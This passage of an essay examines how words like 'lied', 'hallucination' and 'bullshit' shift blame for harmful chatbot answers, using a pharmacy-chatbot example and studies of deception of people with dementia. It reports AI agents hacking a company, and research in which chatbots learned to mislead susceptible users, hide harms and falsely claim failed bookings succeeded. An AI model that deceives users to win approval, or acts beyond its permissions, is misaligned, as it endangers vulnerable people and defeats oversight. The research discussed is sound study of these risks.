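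In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) found clearer effects, though only some were the expected ones. They started with *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait that the auction house Christie's sold for $432,500 in 2018. A Parisian art collective called Obvious had selected, printed and marketed the image, apparently after generating it with lightly adapted code by a young artist, Robbie Barrat, who received none of the money. Christie's had said that an artificial intelligence created the portrait.

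Epstein and colleagues had participants read a story about a similar artwork. Some versions described the AI as a tool used by a human artist, and others described it as an artist acting on its own. The work either sold at a prestigious auction house or broke copyright law and led to a fine. Participants rated how responsible each party was and divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the humans.

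As the argument predicts, participants who read about an AI artist held the AI more responsible and the human artist less. But they also held the technologist who created the learning algorithm more responsible. The human artist received a smaller share of the award or fine, and the technologist a larger one. Epstein and colleagues found no sign that the effect of the wording depended on whether the outcome was good or bad.

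So wording that makes a machine sound like an agent doesn't necessarily protect everyone behind it from blame. The human artist, who uses the system to produce something for the public, is a little like the pharmacy, and the technologist is more like the company that developed the pharmacy's model. If the comparison holds, "the chatbot lied" might move some blame from the pharmacy to the developer. That could be unfair to the developer in version C, where the pharmacy gave the sales instructions, but fairer in version B, where the false reassurance probably came from the model's training. The comparison is loose, though, because making a portrait is very different from giving medical advice. The tool version also drew attention to the human artist, which may explain some of the effect.

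In Joo's experiments, too, a humanlike description lowered the company's blame only when the shares had to add up to 100%. The third step may therefore depend on people treating blame as a fixed amount, which they don't have to do in ordinary conversation. A customer can be furious with both the chatbot and the pharmacy, and learning what the chatbot did can make them angrier at the pharmacy. A court that divides fault into percentages does treat it as a fixed amount, so juries are a good place to look for blame-shifting.

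### When the machine cannot take the blame

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four cases of unintended harm. In one, a confidential manuscript leaked after an editor used an AI system to work on it. In another, an AI system deleted important business data, much as Replit's agent did.

The participants first learned a simplified legal test of fault, based on whether a party had been careless, whether the harm would have happened without that party, and whether the party could have foreseen the harm. They then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Next, Nguyen and colleagues told them that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the 100% again among the other three.

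At first, 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one of their two cases. Nguyen and colleagues had written two cases in which the deployer contributed to the harm and two in which it did not. Participants faulted the AI in about 40% and 37% of answers to the first two, compared with 16% and 10% for the others. The cases differed in other ways, but this is not what one would expect if people blamed either the machine or the company behind it, but not both.

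Some participants treated blaming the AI as an alternative to blaming the people responsible for it. One gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the data and put no separate blame on the company, because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI some fault in the manuscript case, but less than the deployer, whose job was to teach the system not to reveal confidential information.

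Three participants happened to give identical first answers in the manuscript case, and then went different ways:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, all three participants | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant 1 | 10% | 55% | 35% | not allowed |
| Second answer, participant 2 | 12% | 47% | 41% | not allowed |
| Second answer, participant 3 | 25% | 30% | 45% | not allowed |

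Participant 1 moved all 15 points from the AI to the deployer. Participant 2 gave the deployer only 7 and split the other 8 between the victim and the user. Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when some of the AI's fault goes to people other than the company that deployed it. This happened in 71 (73%) of the 97 answers that had given the AI some fault. The leaked blame went only to the victim in 23 answers, only to the user in 31, and to both in 17.

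This measure assumes that the deployer ought to take on all of the AI's fault. There are arguments for that, since employers generally answer for their employees' mistakes, but Nguyen and colleagues don't commit themselves to it. They also tried a more neutral starting point, which keeps the other three parties' fault in the same proportions as before. Without the AI's 15 points, 85 remain, so each share has to grow by a factor of 100/85:

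- Victim: 10 × 100/85 = 11.8%
- Deployer: 40 × 100/85 = 47.1%
- User: 35 × 100/85 = 41.2%

Participant 2's second answer matches these figures almost exactly, so that participant raised everyone's share in proportion and did not favour the company. Participant 3 did favour it, cutting the deployer's share from 40% to 30% even though there was more fault to divide among the three, and raising the victim's share to more than twice the proportional figure. By this stricter measure, blame shifted away from the company in 26 of 95 answers, or 27%.

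The 27% is the better estimate of how often people shifted blame away from the company, because the 73% includes everyone who kept the proportions the same. Even 27% may be a little high, because some of the changes may have been second thoughts. All the participants learned that the AI could not bear fault, so no group answered the same question twice for comparison. Everyone also had the option of blaming the AI before dividing the fault without it, and Participant 3 might have given the deployer 30% even if that option had never been offered.

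Still, the result is troubling for someone in the customer's position. She both used the pharmacy's chatbot and suffered the harm, so any blame shifted to the user or the victim would fall on her. In a real claim, jurors might decide she should have rung a pharmacist instead of trusting a chatbot, which could reduce her compensation.

But the leakage doesn't show that humanlike language protects companies. Nguyen and colleagues did not vary the wording, and their participants blamed the AI after reading plain descriptions of what each party had done. Participants who saw AI as more humanlike also blamed it only slightly more, if at all. Blame had a correlation of 0.12 with ratings of AI's capacity for planning and self-control, and 0.11 with ratings of its capacity for pain and pleasure, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Neither correlation was clearly different from 0. If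 humanlike wording shifts blame by making people think AI has a mind, people who already think so should blame it noticeably more.

However, Nguyen and colleagues asked about the AI systems participants used in daily life, not the one in the story. Joo, as well as Epstein and colleagues, did ask about the AI in the story, and found that people who saw it as more humanlike held it more responsible. Petersen and Almor also found that a general questionnaire about seeing human qualities in animals and objects did not help to predict responsibility ratings for Dr. A.I. People's general views about machines may have little to do with what they think one machine did on one occasion. The weak correlations therefore count against a simple account in which humanlike language gradually makes the public more inclined to excuse companies. They are weaker evidence against the idea that "lied", in a report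 about one chatbot, changes how readers judge that chatbot.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these researchers swapped "lied" for "gave false information" in an otherwise identical report and measured blame. The pharmacy case would be easy to adapt for this. One group would read that the pharmacy's chatbot lied to a customer about two medicines, and another that it gave her false information about them. Both groups would rate how much they blame the chatbot, the pharmacy and the model's developer on separate scales, then divide 100% of the blame among the three. Joo's results differed between these two methods, so using both would show whether the word changes how much people blame the pharmacy or only how they divide a fixed amount of blame.

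The pharmacy's rating could move in either direction. Readers might blame the chatbot and lose interest in the pharmacy, or they might think that a company whose chatbot lies to patients has done something worse than one whose chatbot makes mistakes. Unlike "thinks" and "decides", "lied" normally conveys an accusation, which people may extend to whoever deployed the chatbot.

The experiment would also need to vary what readers know about the chatbot. "Lied" suggests that the chatbot had the correct information, while "gave false information" leaves that open, so readers who see "lied" might blame the chatbot more just because they think it knew the truth. To test this, half of each group should also learn whether the model's context contained nothing about these medicines, as in version A, or the correct warning, as in version C. If the two verbs still produced different ratings among these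 readers, the word itself would be shifting the blame. If the difference disappeared, readers would have been responding to what they inferred from "lied", and a report that stated what was in the model's context could use either verb without changing who got the blame.

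## Are the alternative words any fairer?

A reporter who finds "lied" too strong for the pharmacy's chatbot has several alternatives. "Hallucination" is the usual one. "Confabulation" comes from neurology, where it means filling a gap left by memory damage with a false memory that the patient sincerely believes. R. Emsley proposed "fabrications and falsifications" in the title of a 2023 article on ChatGPT, which Fisher (2024) cites in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*. Others prefer "bullshit", "error" or "false output".

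Using "lied" risks unfairly accusing somebody who has done nothing wrong, while using most of the alternatives risks unfairly excusing somebody who has. The table gives the ordinary associations of each word, which a writer can change by defining it.

| Word | What it suggests about the model | Who seems to be at fault | What a reader may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | It perceived something that wasn't there | Nobody, since hallucinating is a misfortune | A chatbot perceives nothing, and somebody chose to put it in front of customers |
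| Confabulation | It filled a gap without noticing the gap | Nobody | The model may have had the right information |
| Fabrication | It made something up, perhaps knowingly | The model, as if it were a forger | The model may have had no way to tell that the answer was false |
| Bullshit | It answered with no concern for truth | The model, or whoever set it up to talk that way | The model may have taken account of the truth and then contradicted it |
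| Error | It failed at something it was supposed to get right | Nobody in particular, unless someone should have caught it | The false answer may have served a purpose |
| False output | Nothing | Nobody | Why the answer was false, and whether anyone could have prevented it |

These associations can fade as a term becomes technical. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), an article about businesses having to pay for their chatbots' fabrications, defines a hallucination as "a false output", such as a made-up citation or a wrong number. A reader who learned the word this way need not picture a machine seeing things, just as someone who mentions a table leg need not picture an animal. In that article, the word is also compatible with the idea that the company must pay.

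Practically Networked's *A user says Google Gemini lied about saving his medical data* uses "lied" in its headline but opens with a remark about AI hallucinations. Joe D., a retired software tester, was using Gemini 3 Flash to organise his medical records and asked whether it had stored them for later conversations. He says it told him it had, when it hadn't. The evidence for "lied" seems to be that the model later reportedly admitted choosing comfort over truth. But a model can report a past choice it never made, as Shkolnikov's experiment with secret options showed. "Hallucinated" is no better supported, because it is unclear whether the model had information that nothing had been saved. "Gemini told him it had saved his data, and it hadn't" avoids both words. It is also more useful than "false output", because the reader learns what Joe D. was relying on.

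### Is ChatGPT a bullshitter?

Frankfurt set out his idea of bullshit in a 1986 essay. Fisher, following a summary by the philosopher Andreas Stokke, lists four conditions:

1. The bullshitter does not care whether what she says is true.
2. She does not care what her audience believes.
3. She does want to deceive her audience into thinking that she isn't bullshitting.
4. Bullshitting and lying are incompatible.

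A politician visiting a town might say that its people make it the wonderful place it is. He doesn't know or care whether this is true, or whether anyone believes it, as long as they think he is sincere. Frankfurt considered this kind of talk, which he called bullshit, a greater enemy of truth than lies, because a liar at least pays attention to the truth in order to oppose it.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, apply this to chatbots. They reject both "lying" and "hallucinating" because both involve some concern with the truth. On their account, developers build language models to produce text that looks human, and that text only seems to describe the world. Their Scientific American article, *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, makes the same argument for general readers by comparing ChatGPT with Macbeth, who sees a dagger floating towards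 him because eyesight that normally works has failed. Nothing comparable fails when ChatGPT invents a legal case, because it produces invented and real cases in the same way. They therefore hold that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when its answers are true.

Hicks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bullshit. Soft bullshit requires only a lack of concern for truth. Hard bullshit also requires Frankfurt's third condition, an attempt to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They are confident that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit. More tentatively, they suggest that it also produces hard bullshit, if its design can give it intentions, because its designers made it seem concerned with truth. But a forged banknote is also made to seem genuine, and it doesn't intend to mislead anyone. Any intention to mislead seems to belong to the company that made ChatGPT.

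They give three reasons for caring about the word. "Hallucination" may mislead the public about how chatbots work. It may encourage people to see human qualities in them. And if people treat a program as an agent, they may shift blame away from its users and programmers. The second reason also counts against "bullshit", since bullshitting is ordinarily something people do. The experiments on humanlike wording only weakly support the third.

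The Macbeth comparison suggests a better complaint about "hallucination". Someone who hallucinates is unlucky rather than at fault, so the word can make a false answer look like a misfortune that nobody has to answer for. In 2023 a lawyer used ChatGPT to research a legal brief, and it supplied cases that did not exist. Saying that ChatGPT "hallucinated" them makes the lawyer sound like a victim, while calling it a machine for producing plausible text makes readers wonder why he didn't check.

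Fisher thinks this is broadly right, but that Frankfurt's account is harder to apply to chatbots. Hicks and colleagues treat indifference as the absence of an attitude, so anything without a mind is indifferent. Fisher replies that a mindless thing may not say anything at all. Wind in the trees can sound like "shhh", and stones on a beach can happen to spell "hi", but neither has said anything to be indifferent about. Chatbots differ from stones because their designers built them to answer questions in sentences with a conventional meaning. Fisher therefore leaves mental states out and defines "mindless bullshitting" as producing a claim in reply to a factual question without having assessed whether the claim is true.

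By Fisher's definition, whether a chatbot bullshits depends on how its developers set it up. A chatbot that checks its answers against an outside source is not bullshitting, even if the source is wrong. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such event, but ChatGPT described one, including photographers and Major's good-natured smile. When given the same prompt in November, it replied that there was no record of the event. It seemed to Fisher that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers, though other users could still get false stories from similar prompts.

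The definition covers version A of the pharmacy case, where the model had no correct information, as long as nothing checked the answer. It fits version C badly, because the model seems to have taken the warning into account and then left it out. Fisher imagines a system that assesses its outputs and releases only the false ones, and suggests that this would be close to lying rather than bullshitting. "The chatbot was bullshitting" would therefore be too mild for version C. It also seems wrong for the models that contradicted their own neutral answers in Ren and colleagues' tests.

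### Can the word lose its censure?

Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, objects to the moral judgement in the word "bullshit". Frankfurt thought that healthy social institutions depend on respect for truth, and that bullshitters threaten that respect by pursuing an ulterior motive without regard for the truth. Routledge argues that without such a motive, the concept loses its "moral bite". An actor rehearsing a script or a person singing a song is indifferent to whether the words are true, but neither is bullshitting. Routledge thinks chatbots have no ulterior motive either.

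That may be right about the chatbot, but the pharmacy does have a motive. If it offers customers an untested chatbot because it wants sales, it is pursuing sales without regard for whether the answers are true. Frankfurt's criticism could then apply to the pharmacy with its full moral force. Before making that criticism, though, a reporter would need more evidence of indifference than one wrong answer.

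Routledge also denies that models are indifferent to truth. A compass understands nothing about geography, but it responds to the Earth's magnetic field and so helps people find north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" completes a true sentence. Hicks and colleagues could accept this, since they agree that chatbots produce truths too. But their word, "bullshit", doesn't distinguish a chatbot that is right about medicines 99 times in 100 from one that is right only half the time. Both could be equally indifferent to truth, and a customer needs to know which one she is using.

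Fisher's definition of "bullshit" contains no moral term, and she suggests that we might refrain from morally judging the source of a claim when the source is a model. In a philosophy journal, that is probably enough to use the word without Frankfurt's disapproval. In ordinary speech, "bullshit" seems harder to neutralise than "lie". "Jacobo lied, and there was nothing bad about it" sounds coherent, but "The chatbot's answer was bullshit, and there was nothing bad about it" sounds close to a contradiction.

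The remaining judgement may be a low opinion of the answer rather than blame for whatever produced it. We can call a watch junk without blaming the watch. Hicks and colleagues may not want a neutral word anyway. According to Routledge, they hoped their framing would deter students from using chatbots, and it could hardly do that without conveying disapproval.

Routledge prefers words for particular faults to "blanket moral judgements", and suggests "botsplaining" for confident explanation with no basis and "botlicking" for sycophancy. The false reassurance in version B could count as botlicking. These words identify the fault more precisely than "bullshit" does. But they echo "mansplaining" and "bootlicking", which are insults, so they still express disapproval, though of a more specific fault.

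### Guidance for journalists

The Associated Press (AP), whose Stylebook many newsrooms follow, advises journalists not to attribute human characteristics to AI systems or use gendered pronouns for them. It also reminds journalists that people with their own biases and aims build these systems, according to Meir in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*. It asks them to cover how well a system works and who makes money from it.

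Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, an October column by Anika Collier Navaroli, quotes a September 2026 warning from the AP: "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want, or understand." The AP told journalists to explain instead what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and whom it could affect. This advice is more useful than the warning because reporters can follow it without taking a side on whether machines understand anything.

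Navaroli compares AI agents that "go rogue" to a child in her family who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi without help, having learned on an earlier holiday that the password was just a surname and a room number. Nobody would say that the child had escaped containment, so the comparison is a good argument against melodramatic language. It is a weaker argument against attributing agency to AI, because the child wanted to play a game and knew how to get online.

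News organisations do not always follow the AP's advice, even with stories that the AP distributes. In June 2026 the Winnipeg Free Press ran one under a headline about chatbots that "continue to pose as doctors". *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that chatbots on five websites claimed to hold a Pennsylvania medical licence and gave a false licence number when prompted. A reporter had selected a ready-made character or, where necessary, typed a description that would generate a doctor. "Pose" suggests instead that the chatbots set out to pass as doctors, and it leaves out the people who set up the characters. The verb did not stop anyone from pursuing a company, though, since the state had already sued Character.AI over similar output.

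In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, collect headlines such as "AI Models that Lie, Cheat and Plot Murder" and "Anthropic's New AI Model Shows Ability to Deceive and Blackmail". They argue that such wording helps AI companies distance themselves from the harm their products cause. Instead of "The chatbot changed its mind", they suggest "The chatbot produced inconsistent outputs". This no longer implies that the chatbot has a mind, but it still doesn't mention the company responsible, so on its own it does little for the accountability they want.

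The most detailed method comes from the linguist Emily M. Bender and Nanna Inie, who led the study of trust in AI products described earlier. Their paper, *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026), recommends three steps: notice humanlike wording, find an alternative, and practise using it until it becomes a habit. They sort the wording into categories, including thinking, emotion, communication, agency and comparisons with human jobs. They class "ChatGPT struggles with this", for instance, as emotion. They admit that some of their replacements are clunky, but see some benefit in making people stop and consider what a system does.

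| Usual wording | Bender and Inie's replacement | How it works in the pharmacy case |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Success condition | Well: "the pharmacy made a sale the success condition" names the people who chose it |
| Hallucination | Undesirable output | Badly in version C, where the false answer may have been just what the sales instructions rewarded |
| Chatbot | Conversation simulator | Accurate about the mechanism, but the customer was seeking real advice |
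| ChatGPT assisted students | The students used ChatGPT | "The customer used a chatbot" makes the customer the one who acted |

The last replacement follows from their rule that writers should give agency to the people who use a system. That seems fair when a student hands in a chatbot's essay. It is less fair to the pharmacy's customer, who used the chatbot because the pharmacy offered it. Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors sometimes shifted blame onto users and victims, and making the customer the subject of the sentence might encourage that. Writers could follow the same rule and avoid this risk with "The pharmacy used a chatbot to advise customers."

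Rewording may also achieve less than its advocates hope. Inie's own study found that it had no overall effect on trust. *The Embodied Hijack* (Macrine, 2026) argues that people attribute intentions to fluent machines even when they know there is no mind inside, because throughout human evolution only living beings could converse. If so, people's reactions should depend on how a system behaves, whatever they believe about it. Macrine concludes that designers should change the interface instead of trying to educate users. This is a hypothesis, but it gives a reason to doubt that a carefully worded headline would much change how customers react to a friendly assistant they have chatted with for weeks.

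### What plain wording can leave out

In the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 29 August the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an account of the incident that described three successive "secret AI civilizations", the last of which took over part of OpenAI. The next day Anil Seth, who studies consciousness at the University of Sussex, called the account "dangerously misleading". *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) reports that Seth accepted that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and thought this showed a need for much better testing and isolation of such systems, but objected to the account's use of human language to describe them.

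Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, defends humanlike description because it predicts behaviour better. Some agents in the incident worked on tasks that brought them no immediate benefit. They divided into planners and executors, and some persuaded others to sacrifice themselves, while a few argued or refused to cooperate. This behaviour is consistent with describing the agents as algorithms acting as their training had conditioned them to. But Goedecke points out that this description needs a new explanation for each act of cooperation, whereas anyone who expected the agents to act roughly like people would have been less surprised. Humanlike description also doesn't require claims about inner states, just as people can say that Amazon "wants" something without supposing that it has feelings.

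This argument justifies some humanlike words much better than others. A security engineer who reads that one agent "persuaded" another learns that an agent's messages can change what another agent does, so she should monitor the messages. "Civilization" doesn't obviously help her predict anything. The comparison with Amazon also doesn't extend to blame, because Amazon has people inside it who can answer for a lie and an AI agent doesn't.

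Overly cautious wording could also leave the pharmacy's customers worse off. Suppose tests on version C show that the chatbot leaves out warnings when its instructions reward sales, and includes them when they don't. "The chatbot produced a false output" would be true, but it sounds like an isolated fault that an engineer could fix by correcting one fact. "The chatbot misleads customers when that helps sales" gives people reason to expect the same with other medicines. A reporter who avoids the second sentence for fear of anthropomorphism withholds what customers most need to know.

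Weatherby (2026), in the New York Times essay *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They’re Human*, takes the other side, though with exceptions. Weatherby sees no harm in saying that a dog loves its owner, or in addressing a chatbot as "you", but thinks the trouble starts inside AI research with words like "cheating" and spreads to headlines and policy. In one example, researchers at Anthropic compared their models to Edmund in *King Lear*, who notices that people brand him as base and decides to become worse. The researchers thought that a model which learns to cheat in one area may take on the identity of a wrongdoer and misbehave more broadly. Weatherby asks why experts talk about computer programs as if they had souls.

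The comparison is theatrical, but it implies that one kind of misbehaviour will lead to others, perhaps because models trained on human writing absorb the connections people make between kinds of wrongdoing. Saying "the model exploited a flaw in the scoring program" avoids blame, but gives no reason to expect further misbehaviour. Researchers can test whether the misbehaviour spreads without deciding whether a model can be wicked. Weatherby's worry is stronger for readers who see "cheat" in a headline without this explanation. But the essay concedes that models keep doing things that might count as crimes in other circumstances, so plainer language should not make the incidents sound trivial.

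### The words companies choose

People who reject mental vocabulary for AI can find it hard to avoid. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026), an AI executive at Microsoft, describes AI systems as "sequence completion engines" with no innate preferences or underlying motivations, but then warns of a system that "believes it may be conscious" and thinks it has rights. "Believes" may be meant loosely here, but the warning would be difficult to state without it or a similar word.

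Suleyman is criticising the constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026. It sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have. Anthropic wrote it primarily for Claude and uses it in training. Moral words serve a different purpose in such a document than in a headline. A developer that trains a model on an instruction like "do not deceive users" is setting a standard that it hopes the model will learn to meet. The developer need not think that the model would deserve blame for falling short.

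A developer that uses a moral word for its own model has little reason to complain when a customer uses it too. A company that called its model honest when the answers were good, but spoke of hallucinations when they were bad, would be claiming a virtue for its product while treating the matching vice as a technical fault. Similarly, if researchers at a company use "cheating" to explain their model's behaviour, a journalist who repeats the word has not invented the accusation, although she should still give her readers the explanation behind it.

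Neutral words can suit a company just as well as humanlike ones. Kinney Drugs, a pharmacy chain in Vermont and New York, introduced an AI phone assistant in May 2026 and named it Burt, after the chain's founder. *A pharmacy chain in Vermont implemented AI for efficiency* (Alfred, 2026) reports complaints from nearly a dozen customers, including some about orders for incorrect dosages. One woman approved refills she didn't need because she couldn't tell which drug the assistant was naming. In its terms, Kinney warns that Burt "may be misleading or contain errors and omissions".

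Apart from the name, that warning would satisfy most critics of anthropomorphism. It also gives the company an excuse, because it presents errors as something customers should expect rather than something Kinney should prevent. Nobody in Alfred's article says that Burt lied. The humanlike name does not seem to have protected the company much either. Some customers called Burt "he" but still held the pharmacy responsible, and a few took their prescriptions elsewhere. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that a carefully worded disclaimer may do more to excuse a company than a headline that carelessly says an AI lied.

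### One headline, three ways

Suppose an editor rejects the headline "Chatbot lied to customer about mixing medicines" and asks for alternatives.

A reader of the headline "Chatbot hallucinated advice on mixing medicines" would gather that the answer had no basis in anything available to the model. That is true in version A. It is doubtful in version B, where the model answers correctly if a customer asks neutrally, and false in version C, where the warning was in the model's context. The headline avoids an unproven accusation against the chatbot, but it leaves out the pharmacy and so could excuse the business that offered the advice.

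The headline "Pharmacy's chatbot told customer unsafe drug mix was safe" is true in all three versions. It identifies the business, the false claim and the danger without saying what the model knew or why it gave that answer. A reporter with a copy of the conversation and a pharmacist's confirmation that the advice was wrong could publish it on the first day.

**"Chatbot left out drug warning after pharmacy told it to sell."** Only version C would justify this headline. It states that the warning was available and that the pharmacy gave the sales instructions, and most readers will take "after" to mean that the instructions caused the omission. It avoids "lied" and "deceived" but is more damaging to the pharmacy than the headline the editor rejected. Before printing it, the reporter would need to see the instructions and, ideally, the results of asking the same question many times with the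 sales reward removed.

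## What changes when the listener is a child, has dementia or is in crisis?

Most people who read a headline about the pharmacy's chatbot can judge it for themselves, but the customer may be less able to judge the chatbot's advice. Suppose she is eighty-four, lives alone and has dementia. She has asked the chatbot the same question twice that morning and can't remember which tablets she has taken. The chatbot tells her that her two medicines are safe together.

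Children, people with dementia and people in crisis are vulnerable recipients, meaning that age, illness or circumstances make them less able to detect or withstand a false impression. A small child may not know what a chatbot is, while a person with dementia may know and then forget. Someone in crisis may know but be too frightened or too eager for reassurance to check the answer. Vulnerability might change whether an answer counts as deception, how morally wrong it is, who is accountable for it, and how the word "lied" affects the person who hears it.

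### When does a false impression count as deception?

Much of the debate about deceiving vulnerable people concerns care robots. Paro, a furry robot seal, coos and moves its head when people stroke it or talk to it. Its makers wanted a therapeutic object that would remind people of a pet, and did not intend anyone to take it for a real seal. The ethicists Tom Sorell and Heather Draper think deception requires intentionally creating a false belief, so they see no deception in using Paro.

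Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) disagree in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*. They judge deception by what the person ends up believing, regardless of anyone's intent. In their view, a woman who believes that a robot cares about her has been deceived. One of their examples is the baby dolls that some care homes give to people with dementia to bring back memories and start conversations. The manufacturers made these dolls as children's toys, but some residents believe they are real babies, try to feed them and give up their own beds for them.

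Sorell and Draper could reply that the dolls mislead the residents without deceiving them. If a doll can deceive, the word "deceive" no longer distinguishes a toy that somebody misunderstood from a system that developers rewarded for causing misunderstandings. That distinction is worth keeping for chatbots, because training can favour misleading replies.

Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, distinguishes three things a robot might deceive people about:

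- **The outside world.** A medical robot misdescribes a patient's health to sell her treatment.
- **A state the robot lacks.** A robot says that it is tired or in love.
- **A capacity the robot conceals.** A robot turns its eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording.

Danaher thinks the second kind is usually not deception. We can't inspect other people's feelings, so we have to judge them by behaviour. If a robot consistently behaves as though it cares, in all the ways we would expect, we are justified in treating its care as genuine. A robot with painted eyes would fail this test, because it couldn't describe what somebody was wearing or follow her with its gaze.

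This test is much harder for a vulnerable person to apply. Someone who has forgotten how the robot behaved yesterday can't notice if it behaves differently today, and a toddler doesn't know what to check. So even if Danaher is right about an attentive adult, the same signal could mislead a child.

Tarsney's standard for deception is also difficult to apply here. It depends on what the listener would believe after seeing all the public information and having enough time to think. The pharmacy's customer might never reach a settled belief, because she would forget what she had read. We could instead ask what she would conclude without dementia. This seems the better reading, since otherwise nobody could deceive a person with severe dementia. That conclusion would resemble Grotius's view that a falsehood could not injure someone's right to judge if that person lacked the power to judge.

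It is also hard to tell what people with dementia believe about robots. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 studies and found many remarks that seem to express false beliefs. One person called a motionless robot dog "dead, poor old sod". Another wanted to take a talking robot out to dinner, "but she wasn't hungry". A third greeted a robot as "little dog" and stroked it, but then said it could easily be "a regular one", except that it couldn't say anything. She seems to have known it wasn't a real dog while treating it like one. *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* calls this "partial deception", in which people respond to a machine emotionally and socially although they know what it is.

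Wang and colleagues conclude that these studies cannot show which features of a robot deceive people, or when. Vulnerable people are more likely to form false beliefs, but a false belief shows only that something misled the person. To call it deception in the functional sense, we also need evidence that misleading them served some purpose.

### Models that learned whom to mislead

A system that misleads only the people most likely to fall for it provides some of that evidence. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training that produced this pattern in models that are now old. The researchers had a chatbot talk to simulated users, who gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, then trained it towards the replies users liked, and repeated the process several times.

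In one set of conversations, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs. When every user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them and leave out the harmful consequences. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users reward such replies. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the others appropriate advice. The descriptions implied that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but it also learned to target them when the descriptions contained no such hints.

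Ignorance cannot easily explain the bad advice, because the same model gave good advice to nearly everyone else. But as with the false reassurance in version B of the pharmacy case, the users may have rewarded the advice because they liked hearing it, not because it misled them.

Another of their tasks avoids this problem. A user asked the chatbot to book a ticket and didn't see the error when the booking failed. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The good rating depended on the user's false belief, since she would have been less pleased had she known about the failure. This is a clearer case of functional deception, although the user's only weakness was that she couldn't see what the chatbot had done.

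Williams and colleagues had difficulty removing these habits. The therapy chatbot remained harmful even when ordinary safety examples made up as much as 75% of its training data, although it scored better on standard safety tests. Having another model filter out harmful conversations stopped the booking chatbot from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of booking. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the therapy chatbot scored no differently from the original model on tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which shows that an average score can hide serious harm to a small group.

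All the users were simulated, so these results cannot show how often real chatbots target real people. They do show that targeting can emerge from an ordinary training signal without any developer wanting it. The same incentive could affect someone with delusions. A man who thinks his neighbours are watching him may reward a chatbot for agreeing, and training on his ratings would then favour agreement. The chatbot would only have to affirm his false belief, not invent one. This is an extrapolation, but in a task about politics the chatbot did learn to agree with even the most extreme views.

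### Comforting lies in dementia care

Nurses and families also go along with false beliefs, often out of kindness. In *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies*, Murray, Thompson and colleagues (2024) recorded what staff said to patients with moderate to severe dementia on two hospital wards in north-east England. In 338 hours, they noted 250 lies by 63 staff. They counted anything short of the whole truth as a lie, so some of the 250 would not meet the traditional definition.

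One patient kept calling for their mother. A healthcare assistant said, "She's at home. She's fine," and the patient stopped asking. In another case, a nurse offered a patient "a little drink" without saying that it contained paracetamol. The nurse was kind and wanted to help, and the patient drank it. Both falsehoods worked, but the second is harder to justify because it also got the patient to take a medicine she might have refused had she known what it was.

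Such lies, often called therapeutic lies, are common. *Fake bus stops for persons with dementia?* cites earlier findings that more than 90% of carers occasionally lie to the people they look after. The Institute of Public Health in Ireland's *Therapeutic lying and approaches to dementia care in Ireland* reports that lying to patients was never acceptable under existing professional codes, although health professionals, unpaid carers and people with dementia accepted it in some circumstances.

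*The use of therapeutic untruths by learning disability nursing students* reports that opponents regard therapeutic lies as a betrayal of trust or even a form of abuse. Sparrow and Sparrow's *In the hands of machines?* (2006) makes a philosophical version of this objection to robot companions for older people. They argue that we have a duty to see the world as it is, although they consider failing in it only a minor fault. They also argue that most of us want to be loved, not merely to believe that we are. Few people would exchange their lives for a machine that simulated a better one, and accepting a robot that only seems to care is a similar exchange.

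The Sparrows think the delusion itself harms the older person. They think the wrong is in intending to deceive her, even for her own happiness, because that treats her as an object to manipulate. The Sharkeys think deception by robots is wrong when it harms individuals or society, whether or not anyone intended to deceive, so they can accept some comforting illusions that the Sparrows would reject.

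The Sparrows' argument is persuasive when a lucid person mistakes a robot for a friend, because she could find a real friend if she knew the truth. It is less persuasive when a widow with advanced dementia asks every afternoon when her husband will be home, because the truth cannot bring him back. *Disclosure of Spousal Death to Patients with Dementia* sets out the dilemma. Telling her respects her right to know and may help her adjust to the loss, but if she keeps forgetting, she may suffer the shock of his death each time she is told.

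*What is truth?*, a British inquiry by the Mental Health Foundation, reached a compromise which Murray and colleagues summarise as starting from the truth and lying only as a last resort to reduce distress. This seems sensible, because there is often a kind reply that isn't false. A carer can ask the widow what her husband is like, or what she would cook for him. These questions may leave her false belief in place, but they don't add another falsehood.

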